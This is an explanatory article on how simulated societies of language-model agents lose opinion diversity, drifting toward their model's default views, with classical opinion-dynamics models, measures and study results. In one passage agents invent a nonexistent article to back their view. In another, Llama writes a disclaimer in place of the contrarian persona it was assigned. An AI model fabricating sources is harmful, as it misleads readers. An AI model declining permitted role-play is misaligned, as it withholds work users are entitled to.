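# Echo chambers and loss of opinion diversity in simulated societies of language-model agents

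## What a simulated society is and how its opinions are measured

A generative social simulation is a computer model of a population in which a large language model plays every member. The researcher writes a description of each simulated person, lets these agents read and answer one another's messages, and records how their opinions and connections change. The method grew out of agent-based modelling, in which a programmer gives each individual a few rules and observes how the group behaves. Thomas Schelling's segregation models of the early 1970s are a famous early example. In the newer simulations, opinions that were initially far apart repeatedly converge, often on one side of the question, and agents that can choose whom to follow tend to form like-minded groups.

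Older agent-based models represent opinions as numbers and model conversations as calculations on them. Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, objected that this loses the wording of what people say to one another and leaves no direct way to include differences of background and worldview. Language-model agents read and answer in ordinary sentences, and their personas (the descriptions they have to act out) can be as varied as the people in a survey sample. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, took their personas from the American National Election Studies, a survey of US voters.

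Simulated societies are also attractive because social media companies have restricted what researchers can see, and an experiment on a live feed needs the owner's cooperation. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) instead ran 13,835 agents on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini through five versions of a Twitter-like feed and picked the most promising one for a later trial with people. Researchers disagree about how well such agents stand in for people, and Larooij and Törnberg's (2025) review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, strongly criticizes the field on that point.

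### One round, step by step

*Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) uses a design with all the usual parts. Twenty-five agents discuss one contested question, such as whether immigration levels should go up or down, for ten rounds. One small open model (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B or Qwen2.5-7B) writes for all of them.

Before the simulation starts, each agent receives a persona with a job, such as nurse or shop owner, and a concern related to that job. For example, when the topic is climate policy, the factory worker works "at a plant that employs half the town". Each agent is also assigned a stance on a seven-step scale from strongly against (−1) through neutral (0) to strongly for (+1). Twelve agents start on each side and one starts neutral. Thirteen agents get an extra sentence telling them that, like people, they give more weight to information that supports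 their beliefs.

In the first round, each agent sees only its persona and the question, and writes a short answer. In each later round, its prompt also includes its own previous answer and those of its neighbours, the agents the network links it to, and it writes a new answer. In a fully connected network, an agent's neighbours are all 24 others; in the two sparser networks, it has six or seven on average. Agents also declare a stance and a degree of confidence, but their neighbours see only the written answers. All agents write at the same time in each round.

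A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next on its own, so an agent's memory is whatever earlier text the program puts back into the prompt. In this design, that is a single round. Li and colleagues kept the last five steps. Chuang and colleagues compared a growing list of everything an agent had written or read with a summary that the agent kept revising. The choice matters because an agent can only stay consistent with a position that is still in its prompt.

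Fadel and colleagues used a different model, Gemma-2-9B, to turn the text into a number. This scorer is given the question, an explanation of its two poles and one answer, but not who wrote it, and assigns one of the seven labels. As a check, one of the researchers labelled 1,473 answers by hand. The scorer chose the same label for 61.8% of them and came within one step for 92.5%. Where the two differed, the scorer mostly chose the more extreme label. The scorer can track a group of 25 as it moves along the scale, but a slight shift towards the extremes may come from the scoring rather than the group.

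Other teams measure opinions differently, which affects what a simulation can find. In the simulation by Chuang and colleagues, two of ten agents meet at each of 100 steps. One writes a tweet, the other reports its reaction, and a classifier rates the reaction on a scale from −2 to +2. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) measures stance without labels, as the difference between a post's similarity to a reference text for the proposition and its similarity to one against it. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026), an agent accepts, rejects or ignores an opponent's argument, and the program then moves the agent's opinion one step closer, one step away or not at all on a seven-point scale. The agent's opinion therefore cannot change by more than one step per exchange, whatever the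 agent writes.

Simulated platforms often leave out stance. At each step in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, one randomly chosen user may write a post about a news item, repost something or follow someone. The user's timeline holds ten posts, five from accounts it follows and five popular ones from accounts it does not. The researchers then study the network of followers.

### The classical models of opinion change

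Mathematicians and sociologists had described groups that talk their way to agreement, or fail to, decades before anyone could put a language model in the role. Their equations remain the usual point of comparison. Write xᵢ(t) for the opinion of agent i in round t. In the model that Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each agent's next opinion is a weighted average of everyone's current ones:

xᵢ(t+1) = aᵢ₁x₁(t) + aᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + aᵢₙxₙ(t)

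The weight aᵢⱼ is the trust that i places in j. No weight is negative, and each agent's weights add up to 1.

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, are in a row. A and C each give half their weight to their own opinion and half to B's, while B gives a third to each of the three opinions. A starts at +1, B at 0 and C at −0.3.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.23 | −0.15 |
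| 2 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The agents' opinions are converging to 0.20. This is slightly below the average starting opinion of 0.23 because B, whom everyone hears, has more influence than A or C. A and C come to agree even though they never read each other. According to the general condition in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002), a group reaches consensus from any starting opinions if, after enough rounds, every pair of agents has some agent whose opinion influences both.

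That condition is easy to meet, so the model was hard to reconcile with the many real communities that stay divided. In 1964, Robert Abelson asked "what on earth one must assume" for a mathematical model of this kind to produce two camps.

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen got lasting disagreement by tying each agent to its initial opinion. With gᵢ as the strength of the tie, between 0 and 1, the rule becomes:

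xᵢ(t+1) = gᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − gᵢ)[aᵢ₁x₁(t) + … + aᵢₙxₙ(t)]

If the three agents above all have g = ½, their opinions settle at about 0.70, 0.11 and −0.16, closer together than they started. Under this rule, the agents can reach a consensus only if all those with any attachment to their starting view began with the same opinion.

Bounded confidence comes closer to what Abelson was looking for. In the Hegselmann-Krause version, each agent adopts the plain average of all opinions within a distance ε of its own, including its own. If four agents start at −0.9, −0.5, +0.5 and +0.9 and ε is 0.5, the two on the left average only their own two opinions and meet at −0.7, while the two on the right meet at +0.7. The two pairs are now 1.4 apart, which is more than ε, so their opinions stop changing. If ε is 1.2, the two inner agents also count each other's opinions, and all four agents reach 0 in three rounds.

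The same thing happens with more agents. Hegselmann and Krause started 625 agents with random opinions between 0 and 1. With ε at 0.01, 38 different opinions survived; with 0.15 the agents ended in two camps, and with 0.25 in one. In the 0.15 case, the split starts at the edges. An agent at the end of the scale has neighbours on one side only, so it moves towards the centre and joins others in a dense cluster. The cluster pulls in agents from the thinner regions around it, including some from the centre, until a gap wider than ε permanently separates left from right.

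Guillaume Deffuant, Gérard Weisbuch and others proposed a version in which agents meet in random pairs. If their opinions differ by no more than ε, both move to the midpoint; otherwise neither moves. Lorenz's *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (2007) compares the two versions. In both, when all agents have the same ε, the clusters that remain at the end are more than ε apart. In the pairwise version, the population's average opinion also never changes, because each compromise moves two agents by equal amounts in opposite directions. This kind of compromise therefore cannot explain why a simulated population shifts as a whole towards one side.

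Nobody has written down the rule by which a language-model agent changes its opinion, so researchers can only run the agents and fit equations to the results. Probine and colleagues fitted the DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen models, adding a term for the language model's own leaning on the topic. They also tried a softer form of bounded confidence, in which a neighbour's weight shrinks steadily as its opinion gets further from the agent's. This is one sense of homophily, the tendency of similar individuals to connect with or choose one another, because similar agents have more influence, although the links between agents stay fixed.

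### Homogenisation, camps and echo chambers

Opinion homogenisation is a fall in the spread of stances within a population over time. A population can homogenise considerably and still hold several views. Consensus, polarisation and fragmentation describe the state a population has reached. Cau and colleagues treat them as mutually exclusive. In consensus everyone shares one view, in polarisation opinions cluster around two opposing poles, and in fragmentation more than two clusters remain. Actual runs rarely fit these categories neatly, so researchers have to set cutoffs. Fadel and colleagues count a run as a consensus only if all 25 agents have exactly the same stance. They call it one-sided convergence if no agents remain on one side of the question, and near convergence if the smaller side has shrunk to six agents or fewer.

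The literature uses "polarisation" in more than one sense. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), it means that a group's average score moves towards either end of the scale. If three reviewers score a piece of code 3, 4 and 5 out of 5, discuss it, and all say 5, the group has polarised by this definition but reached a consensus by that of Cau and colleagues. It is clearer to use "polarisation" for two opposed camps and "extremity" when a whole group moves to one end. Becoming more extreme and losing diversity are independent changes. For example, reviewers who go from 2, 3 and 4 to 3, 3 and 3 have lost all their diversity without becoming more extreme.

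An echo chamber is a group whose members mostly hear views like their own. The term concerns who hears whom, and leaves open how extreme the views are or whether anybody has changed theirs. (How common echo chambers are among people is a contested question.)

A population can be uniform without echo chambers. If all 25 agents read each other and all end up at +1, each hears only agreement, but there are no other views to shut out. Fadel and colleagues ran into this problem when they wanted to test whether like-minded agents were neighbors in the 72 discussions held on their two sparser networks. They couldn't test this in 32 of those discussions because one side had disappeared by the last round.

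Echo chambers can also form without anyone changing their opinion. Imagine three agents in favour of something and three against, each following agents on both sides. If they all gradually unfollow the agents they disagree with and follow their own side instead, they end up in two perfect echo chambers. The simulation in *Can We Fix Social Media?* is of this type. Its users have a party affiliation from the survey data, and the model contains no step in which they could change it, but they still sort themselves by party.

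### Three measures

For the spread of opinions the standard measure is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. With N agents and a mean stance m:

variance = [(x₁ − m)² + … + (x_N − m)²] / N

On an opinion scale from −1 to +1, four agents with opinions of −1, −1, +1 and +1 have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the highest possible. The variance is 0 if all four agents have an opinion of +0.5.

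In the DeGroot example above, the variance falls from 0.31 to 0.001 in four rounds. Some papers report its square root, the standard deviation, which Chuang and colleagues call diversity. Neither measures where the agents are on the scale, since four agents at +1 and four neutral agents both have a variance of 0. A careful study therefore also reports the mean or the average distance from neutral.

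Echo chambers need a measure of ties. The E-I index (external minus internal) takes the number of ties between groups, E, and the number inside groups, I:

E-I index = (E − I) / (E + I)

If eight of ten ties are inside a group and two are between groups, the value is (2 − 8)/10 = −0.6. The value is −1 if all ten are inside a group and +1 if all ten are between groups.

In Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, the E-I index averaged −0.84 over five runs on GPT-4o-mini, meaning that about 92 of every 100 ties were between users in the same political group.

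The E-I index has a weakness when groups differ in size. If nine tenths of a population belong to one party and everyone makes ties at random, about 82% of ties will fall inside a party anyway, and the index stands at −0.64 with no homophily whatsoever. Assortativity, a coefficient that the physicist Mark Newman introduced, corrects for this. Let s be the share of ties inside groups, and s₀ the share to expect if the same agents, each with the same number of ties, had connected at random:

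assortativity = (s − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

When two groups have equally many ties, s₀ = 0.5, so if eight of ten ties are within a group, the result is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6. In the lopsided population, s and s₀ are both 0.82, so the result is 0.

When groups have equally many ties, assortativity is the E-I index with the sign reversed, and the two measures diverge as the groups become unequal. When stances are numbers and there are no predefined groups, researchers use the correlation between the stances of connected agents. Fadel and colleagues tested for the same pattern by shuffling the agents' sides 20,000 times over the fixed network and checking how often chance alone put as many like-minded agents next to each other as in the actual arrangement.

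### One model behind many agents

All these measures treat the agents as separate individuals, although the same model usually generates the text for all of them. Economists and computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single pathogen can destroy the harvest of a region that has planted only one crop.

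Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a monoculture can do harm even without such a shock. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of applicants. A shared algorithm ranks applicants more accurately than either firm's staff, so each firm has reason to adopt it, yet the two together can end up with worse hires than if both had kept their own judgement. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives a related numerical example, in which half the applicants are highly productive and each firm's software can screen either CVs or cover letters, which are equally informative. If the firms screen different documents, 73% of the people they hire are highly productive, compared with 69% if both screen the same one, because their mistakes are then no longer independent. How much this matters in general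 is debatable. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) defends using several algorithms on informational grounds only where the single algorithm is about as good as each of the others.

When a simulated society runs on one model, its members have the same training and the same leanings, and differ only in their prompts and in the randomness in how the model picks words. Ballestero and colleagues measured how alike copies of a model are before they interact. They asked people and 16 language models open questions with many valid answers, such as naming a city, with no reward for matching anyone. For all 16 models, two independent copies gave the same answer substantially more often than two people did. Giving the copies personas modelled on the human participants reduced the agreement.

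Mixing different models only partly solves the problem. Pairs of different models in that experiment still matched more often than pairs of people. Ganesh and colleagues studied teams of agents such as Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2 that reviewed code, job applications and scientific papers. Combining models from several developers did not noticeably reduce homogenisation in these teams.

Agents may agree because they were alike from the beginning or because they influenced each other, and the final variance alone can't distinguish the two. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) attributes the initial similarity to how designers specified the system and the influence to the agents' interaction. To separate these effects, Fadel and colleagues paired every discussion with a solo run, in which the same 25 agents start from the same first-round answers and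 continue answering for ten rounds, but each sees only its own earlier text. Conversation can't cause any narrowing of opinions in the solo run, so only the additional narrowing in the discussion counts as the effect of the group.

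## How agents drift towards the model's default opinion

Agents that run on the same model share its default opinion, the position the model tends to express on a topic whatever stance a researcher has assigned. In most experiments that have looked for this effect, agents drift from their assigned stances towards the default opinion, so the population loses diversity. They often drift even when they don't interact with other agents. The evidence comes from pairs of agents and groups of ten to sixty, mostly running on small or older models.

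### Agents that start from a false belief

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the drift in their simulation of paired tweets, posted in 2023 and published in 2024. Ten GPT-3.5 agents discussed 15 topics with a known answer, five each from science, history and common sense. Two agents started at each point on a five-point scale from −2 to +2, so every group began with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.49. The researchers ran each topic once with a true claim, such as that global warming is real, and once with a false one, such as that it is a government conspiracy.

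After 100 exchanges, the groups discussing false claims had an average stance of −1.33, and those discussing true claims had an average of +0.52. The standard deviations had fallen to 0.60 and 0.66, respectively. On global warming, all ten agents finished at the correct end of the scale in both versions.

Two controls tested whether the agents had persuaded one another. In one, the agents kept their personas and initial beliefs but each gave ten opinions without hearing anyone else's. In the other, the researchers dropped the personas and asked the model ten times. The stances again tended towards the truth, so the model had this tendency before any discussion began.

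The most telling runs were those in which no agent held the correct view. When all ten agents began at +2 on the claim that global warming is a conspiracy, the group ended at about −1.3. Averaging cannot produce this shift, because the average of ten identical opinions is the same opinion. Under the DeGroot, Friedkin-Johnsen and bounded-confidence rules, a unanimous group never moves, so something other than the agents' stated opinions must have moved this one.

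The pull was weaker in the opposite direction. Ten agents who began by flatly denying that global warming is real moved only from −2 to −1.2. The averages over all topics show the same asymmetry, at −1.33 for false claims and +0.52 for true ones. Half the distance between these averages, about 0.93, is roughly the strength of the pull towards the truth. Their midpoint, −0.41, reflects a tendency to disagree with a claim whether it is true or false. The classifier that scored the agents' replies probably did not cause the asymmetry, since it matched the majority of three human raters on 84% of 100 replies and showed no systematic bias. Chuang and colleagues suspect that training has taught the model to refute falsehoods more readily than to endorse truths, but they did not test this.

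They then tried to keep the agents' opinions apart by instructing them to show confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits what one already believes. The weak version of the instruction told agents they would be "more likely" to believe supporting information. The strong version told them to believe only supporting information and dismiss the rest completely.

| Instruction | False claim: mean | False claim: standard deviation | True claim: mean | True claim: standard deviation |
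|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.33 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Weak | −0.96 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Strong | −0.90 | 1.24 | −0.10 | 1.52 |

Diversity rises with the strength of the instruction, as it does in older agent-based models with a rule for confirmation bias. But the standard deviation of 1.52 in the bottom row is almost exactly the groups' starting value. These agents had been told to ignore opposing arguments and largely did, so they kept the disagreement the researchers had given them. Even under the strong instruction, groups discussing false claims drifted most of a point towards the truth.

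GPT-4 gave similar results on the science topics, with means of −1.48 and +1.00 without an instruction. Vicuna-33B, an open model of the same period, drifted much less (−0.38 and +0.58 over all 15 topics), and under the strong instruction its groups ended up mildly accepting the false claims (+0.49). The link between confirmation bias and diversity held on all three models, but how strongly the agents drifted towards the truth depended heavily on the model.

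A default opinion may enter a conversation through information that agents make up. The agents' prompt said that they were alone in a room and could not look anything up. When the researchers left this out, 6 of 40 sampled messages mentioned something that no agent had brought up, including a "fascinating article" that did not exist. The agent that invented the article then treated it as a reason for its view.

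### Separating the model's pull from the partner's

In a group of ten agents, it is hard to tell how much of each change of opinion came from the other agent's tweet. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, therefore studied just two agents, who exchanged arguments for five rounds. They used six models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, DolphinMixtral (a variant retrained to remove its alignment), GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast. The agents discussed twelve statements, ranging from "The earth is flat" to "Pizza is better than sushi", and a negated version of each.

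The researchers had a separate copy of the model write a short monologue by a person with the agent's assigned starting opinion, and put it in the agent's prompt. They ran 25 discussions for every combination of starting opinions. After each round, they asked both agents to rate the statement on a five-point scale and averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. They kept this question out of the agents' memory so that it could not influence the discussion.

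They then fitted an equation for how far agent i moves in one round when it is talking to agent j:

change in xᵢ = α(xⱼ − xᵢ) + β(b − xᵢ) + γ(2 − xᵢ) + δ(x₁(0) − xᵢ)

Each term pulls the agent towards some point, and the pull grows with the agent's distance from that point. The α term pulls the agent towards its partner's opinion. The β term is the topic bias, which pulls the agent towards a fixed position b that the researchers estimate for each topic and model. The γ term is an agreement bias, which pulls the agent towards "strongly agree" on any statement. The δ term is an anchoring bias. It applies only to the agent who speaks second and pulls it towards the other agent's opening opinion. All four pulls weaken as the discussion goes on, at rates that the researchers also estimate.

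The negated statements distinguish topic bias from agreement bias. An agent with a settled view that the earth is round will disagree that it is flat and agree that it is not flat, so its b changes sign with the wording. An agent that tends to agree with any statement will move towards +2 both times. DolphinMixtral moved towards +2 on both the claim that Bach is a greater composer than Stravinsky and its negation.

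With five of the six models, the two agents' opinions moved closer together, usually after a single exchange, and both moved towards a point that depended on the topic. Agents that started further from this point moved more. Of the four terms, topic bias alone explained the most movement in every model, and the partner's influence explained the second most in most of them. Agreement bias was strong in Llama, reversed in Qwen and close to zero in GPT-4o-mini and Grok. Anchoring predicted very little in any model.

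Grok was the exception, as the distance between its agents stayed roughly constant. Its agents and those on GPT-4o-mini also changed their opinions least, and their partners' influence tended to outweigh the topic bias, though both effects were small. Grok and GPT-4o-mini were the most capable of the six models, so more capable models may be better at staying in a role. But these two also differ from the others in their training and in how their owners run them, and Brockers and colleagues tested no reasoning models.

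A further experiment tried to change the default opinion through training. The researchers took messages about climate change from the platform Telegram, had GPT-4o-mini sort them by opinion, and chose 725 for each of the five points on the scale. They then fine-tuned a copy of Mixtral on each set, which means they continued its training on that small collection of examples. Agents were drawn to higher points on the scale when their model's training messages expressed higher-scoring opinions. After fine-tuning, an agent told to disagree strongly that climate change is important was drawn to a point on the "disagree" side, which happened with none of the unmodified models. The partner's influence also seemed to grow, though less clearly. The test covered one model and one topic, but it is the best evidence that the default comes from training, because the default changed when the researchers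 changed the training.

### A worked example with thirty agents

Probine and colleagues asked whether the same pull governs larger networks. They ran 30 agents on small versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, with climate change, vaccines and gun control as topics, and linked the agents in several types of random network. The fullest version of their equation is the Friedkin-Johnsen rule with one more term. Leaving out the adjustment for homophily, it is:

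xᵢ(t+1) = s·xᵢ(t) + n·(average of the neighbours' opinions) + g·xᵢ(0) + h·b

Here s is the weight of the agent's current opinion, n the weight of its neighbours' opinions and g the weight of its initial opinion. In the last term, the bias term, b is a single opinion that attracts all agents and h is its weight. The four weights add up to 1.

For each model and topic, the researchers fitted the equation to 24 discussions and used it to predict eight others. Adding the bias term cut the error in the predicted mean opinion by 81% to 88% with Llama and 56% to 66% with Qwen, but by only about a seventh with Gemma on climate change. Stubbornness, the tie to the initial opinion, barely improved the predictions, and once the equation had a bias term, homophily made no measurable difference. The weight of the initial opinion never rose above 0.04, although every agent received a reminder of its assigned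 stance, described as its "stable perspective", before each post.

The fitted values for Llama 3.1 on climate change are s = 0.653, n = 0.018, g = 0.020, h = 0.309 and b = 0.675. Suppose that 30 such agents all read one another and their starting stances are symmetric around 0. For an agent that starts at −1, its current opinion contributes −0.653 in the first round and its initial opinion contributes −0.020. Its neighbours contribute about 0.001, because their opinions nearly cancel out, and the bias term contributes 0.309 × 0.675 = 0.209. The sum is −0.46, so the agent loses more than half of its opposition in one round.

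| Round | Agent starting at −1 | Agent starting at +1 | Group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | −0.46 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| 2 | −0.11 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Final | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.63 |

By the third round, the agent most opposed to the model's default opinion has come to support it. If half the agents begin at each extreme, the variance of opinions falls from 1 to about 0.003. In the DeGroot model these agents would also converge, but to 0, the average of their starting opinions.

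The rest of the equation matters little for this model. If all 30 agents start at −1, they all end at 0.57. If the agents never read each other, and the neighbours' weight goes to each agent's own current opinion instead, the two agents in the table settle at 0.57 and 0.70, almost the same values as before. The agents come very close to a consensus by moving in parallel, with hardly any influence on one another.

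Neighbours have more influence in other combinations of model and topic. For Gemma 3 on gun control, n is 0.165, nearly the same as the weight of the bias term. With those values, the distance between two agents halves in less than two rounds, while the group as a whole takes almost four to cover half the distance to the default. The agents first agree with each other and then drift together towards the default, so if the simulation stopped early, they would appear to have settled on a compromise.

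Adding the bias term did not improve Probine and colleagues' predictions of the variance, and it made some of them slightly worse. Their equation therefore predicts where a population's opinions end up better than it predicts how much disagreement remains.

### The default sets the destination, the network the pace

If each agent drifts on its own, the shape of the network should have little effect on the outcome. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, using 20 agents that ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents talked for 80 rounds about one of eight debatable subjects, including Bitcoin, euthanasia, remote work and the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo. Each agent started for, neutral or against. Another model scored the messages, and the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

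The groups usually came close to consensus. The standard deviation of their final opinions averaged 0.083 over 315 runs, compared with a starting value of around 0.4 in the Bitcoin discussions. But DeGroot's weighted average of the starting opinions was only 32% accurate at predicting whether agents would finish for, neutral or against, about the same as random guessing.

In another 150 runs on Bitcoin and veganism, the researchers started each group with a large majority on one side. Groups that began against Bitcoin tended to stay against it, while groups that began in favour could still turn against it. On veganism, groups tended towards approval instead. The starting opinions had some effect, but which side's majority was likely to last depended on the subject.

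Even a weak pull towards the model's default opinion can move a group most of the way to it in a long discussion. If a group moves 3% of the remaining distance towards the default in each round, it gets about a quarter of the way there after ten rounds and 91% after 80. Simulations of different lengths can therefore give different impressions of the same model.

Disagreement faded, however, at close to the speed that the classical theory predicts. That speed depends on λ, the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights that the agents give one another. λ lies between 0 and 1, and disagreement fades more slowly when it is higher. It is 0 if everyone listens to everyone in the same proportions, and it approaches 1 when agents have few links or mostly listen to themselves. Disagreement should halve every ln 2 / (−ln λ) rounds, which is about 3 rounds for λ = 0.8 and between 6 and 7 for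 λ = 0.9. In the three-agent DeGroot example earlier, λ is 0.5, so the distance between A and C halves every round, from 1.30 to 0.65 to 0.33. The halving times that Yazici and colleagues measured in 110 runs closely followed this formula.

Part of that match comes from the prompts, which in effect asked the agents to carry out DeGroot's averaging. The prompts told "self-confident" agents to give their own previous opinion a weight of 0.80 and others' opinions 0.20, and "open-minded" agents to use 0.60 and 0.40. In 108 runs without these numbers, the final disagreement was twice as large (0.165). The agents did not end at the opinion DeGroot's model predicts even with his rule in their prompts, which strengthens the evidence for a default.

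The equation with the bias term is consistent with both sets of results. The group's average opinion moves towards b at a speed that doesn't depend on who is linked to whom, while the network affects how quickly the differences between agents disappear. How clearly the network's effect shows depends on the weight agents give their neighbours, which was tiny for Llama 3.1 and evidently larger for Gemini agents instructed to listen.

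### What else the bias term may contain

In these equations, the bias term stands for anything that pulls all agents towards one value. The most obvious source is the opinion the model acquired in training, but Probine and colleagues warn that the term may also reflect prompts, typical ways of writing about a topic and the method of measuring stance.

Prompts can pull agents towards the model's default opinion. Chuang and colleagues asked each agent for its "honest belief" and told it to reason step by step, which may encourage the model to drop the role and answer for itself. Personas can also shift a model's opinions in other ways. Sometimes the agent never takes up its role. In one example from Brockers and colleagues, Llama had to write the thoughts of someone who strongly disagrees that vaccinations are necessary. It wrote a disclaimer about the scientific consensus, and the agent built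 on that text scored 1.99 out of 2 in favour of vaccination before the discussion started. In an equation fitted to assigned stances, this agent would appear to have reversed its opinion.

Measurement error is a particular concern in the network of 30 agents. Probine and colleagues checked their automatic stance scores against their own ratings of 100 Llama messages about climate change. The scores were accurate for strong agreement but noisy for sceptical messages, which matter most for judging whether sceptics have changed their minds. Until an agent had posted something, the program scored its prompt instead, so the first change in an agent's recorded stance may partly reflect the difference between a prompt and a post.

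Measurement problems are unlikely to explain the drift entirely. Chuang and colleagues used a classifier, Yazici and colleagues used a general-purpose model as scorer, and Brockers and colleagues used the agents' own ratings. All of them found that agents moved towards a common opinion that averaging could not explain, and an error in one method would be unlikely to appear in the others. The fine-tuning experiment also changed the opinion agents moved towards, while the method of measurement stayed the same.

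Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, applied a stricter test by checking whether the pull estimated from some discussions could predict others. Three agents in a ring ranked the likely diseases for a list of symptoms, then revised their rankings over five rounds after reading one neighbour's answer. The fitted equation gave each agent a hidden "anchor", a fixed belief that keeps drawing it back. With all three language models, the equation matched the discussions used for fitting better than the classical models did, as expected given its larger number of adjustable parameters.

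For Llama-3.1-70B, the equation with anchors explained 44% of the variation in the agents' changes of opinion on held-out discussions, while the DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen models explained about 5%. For Qwen3-32B it did no better than those two models (8% against 10%), and for gpt-oss-20b it did worse than always predicting the average change. Pokharel and Dantu conclude that the anchor is mostly limited to one model on this task. They note that they inferred it from the agents' answers and did not look for it inside the model.

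This result conflicts less with the others than it seems to. The agents had no assigned stances, so each agent's first answer was already the model's own opinion. This makes it hard to tell whether agents are tied to their first answer or to the model's default. The estimated anchors for Qwen3 and gpt-oss were close to the agents' first answers. The drift is easiest to see when researchers ask a model to argue for something it would not say unprompted, as they do in most simulated societies.

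### Factual answers and contested questions

Because all of Chuang and colleagues' topics had a correct answer, their experiment could not distinguish agents that move towards the truth from agents that move towards whatever their model tends to say. In the symptom task, which separates the two, agents can become more confident than any of them was at the start and still be wrong. In one discussion of a COVID case, the probability that the Llama agents gave to the right disease rose from 0.60 to 0.93, above any agent's starting estimate. But across all 30 Llama discussions, the groups settled on the right disease only 43% of the time, compared with 57% for groups on the other two models.

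The two are even easier to tell apart on contested questions, because different models have different defaults. For the four models with the most reliable estimates, the table shows the opinion towards which Brockers and colleagues found that topic bias pulled agents, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mixtral-8x7B | DolphinMixtral |
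|---|---|---|---|---|
| The earth is flat | −1.99 | −1.05 | −1.96 | −0.69 |
| Vaccinations are necessary for public health | 1.79 | 1.26 | 1.99 | 0.86 |
| Abortions should be legal | 1.66 | 1.19 | 1.93 | −0.27 |
| Social media has a positive impact on society | −1.93 | 1.42 | 1.34 | 0.83 |
| Artificial intelligence is dangerous | 1.60 | −1.04 | 0.23 | −1.03 |
| Pizza is better than sushi | −0.30 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.21 |

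All four models pull agents in the same direction on the two questions of fact, but not on abortion, social media and artificial intelligence. For example, a debate about whether artificial intelligence is dangerous would tend towards yes among Llama agents and towards no among Qwen agents, even if both groups started with the same opinions. On the question of taste, the pull is towards the middle, so a population of pizza lovers and sushi lovers would lose its diversity by becoming indifferent.

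Mixtral and DolphinMixtral share a base model and differ mainly in the later training that was meant to remove DolphinMixtral's alignment. Their default opinions on abortion and artificial intelligence still differ widely, which suggests that the final stages of training strongly affect the opinions a simulated society ends up with.

The individual estimates are somewhat uncertain. Llama's agreement bias draws its agents towards +2 on every statement, so a fitted topic pull towards −2 may partly be compensating for that bias. When asked about social media without a role, Llama gave a mildly positive answer (0.78), but its estimated topic pull was strongly negative. Asking a model for its opinion is a useful first check, but the answer does not always predict where its agents' opinions will drift.

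Convergence causes different problems for researchers who simulate societies, depending on whether the question is factual or contested. On a factual question, the researcher knows the right answer and can see that the agents are poor stand-ins for people who reject it, as when a population of climate sceptics gives up its views within a few rounds. On a contested question, a group's move from division to broad agreement looks like a finding about the debate, and the run alone doesn't show that the agreement came from the model's default opinion. Running the same debate on a second model, and again with the statement negated, would expose many such cases with little extra work.

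## What conversation adds to the loss of diversity

Some of a group's loss of diversity would happen even without conversation, because agents drift towards their model's default opinion on their own. Fadel and colleagues used their solo runs to subtract that part, and found that conversation accounted for nearly half of the lost diversity. Agents working alone became more moderate, while groups tended to gather on one side of the question and take stronger positions.

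### The same agents, alone and together

The 25 agents discussed one of four questions without a correct answer: abortion, climate policy, immigration, or whether a country's politics should move left or right. For each combination of model and question, the researchers drew three random starting populations, which made 36 cases. They ran each case four times from the same first-round answers, once solo and once on each of three networks.

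One network is fully connected. In the small-world network, the agents sit in a ring and mostly read their nearest neighbours, with a few links to distant agents. The block network has two communities of 13 and 12 agents, formed without regard to opinion, and about four-fifths of its links stay inside a community.

The table shows the average variance of the agents' stances.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 10, solo | Round 10, fully connected | Round 10, small-world | Round 10, block |
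|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.660 | 0.423 | 0.068 | 0.154 | 0.092 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.554 | 0.270 | 0.011 | 0.175 | 0.043 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.506 | 0.281 | 0.147 | 0.167 | 0.156 |
| All three | 0.573 | 0.324 | 0.075 | 0.165 | 0.097 |

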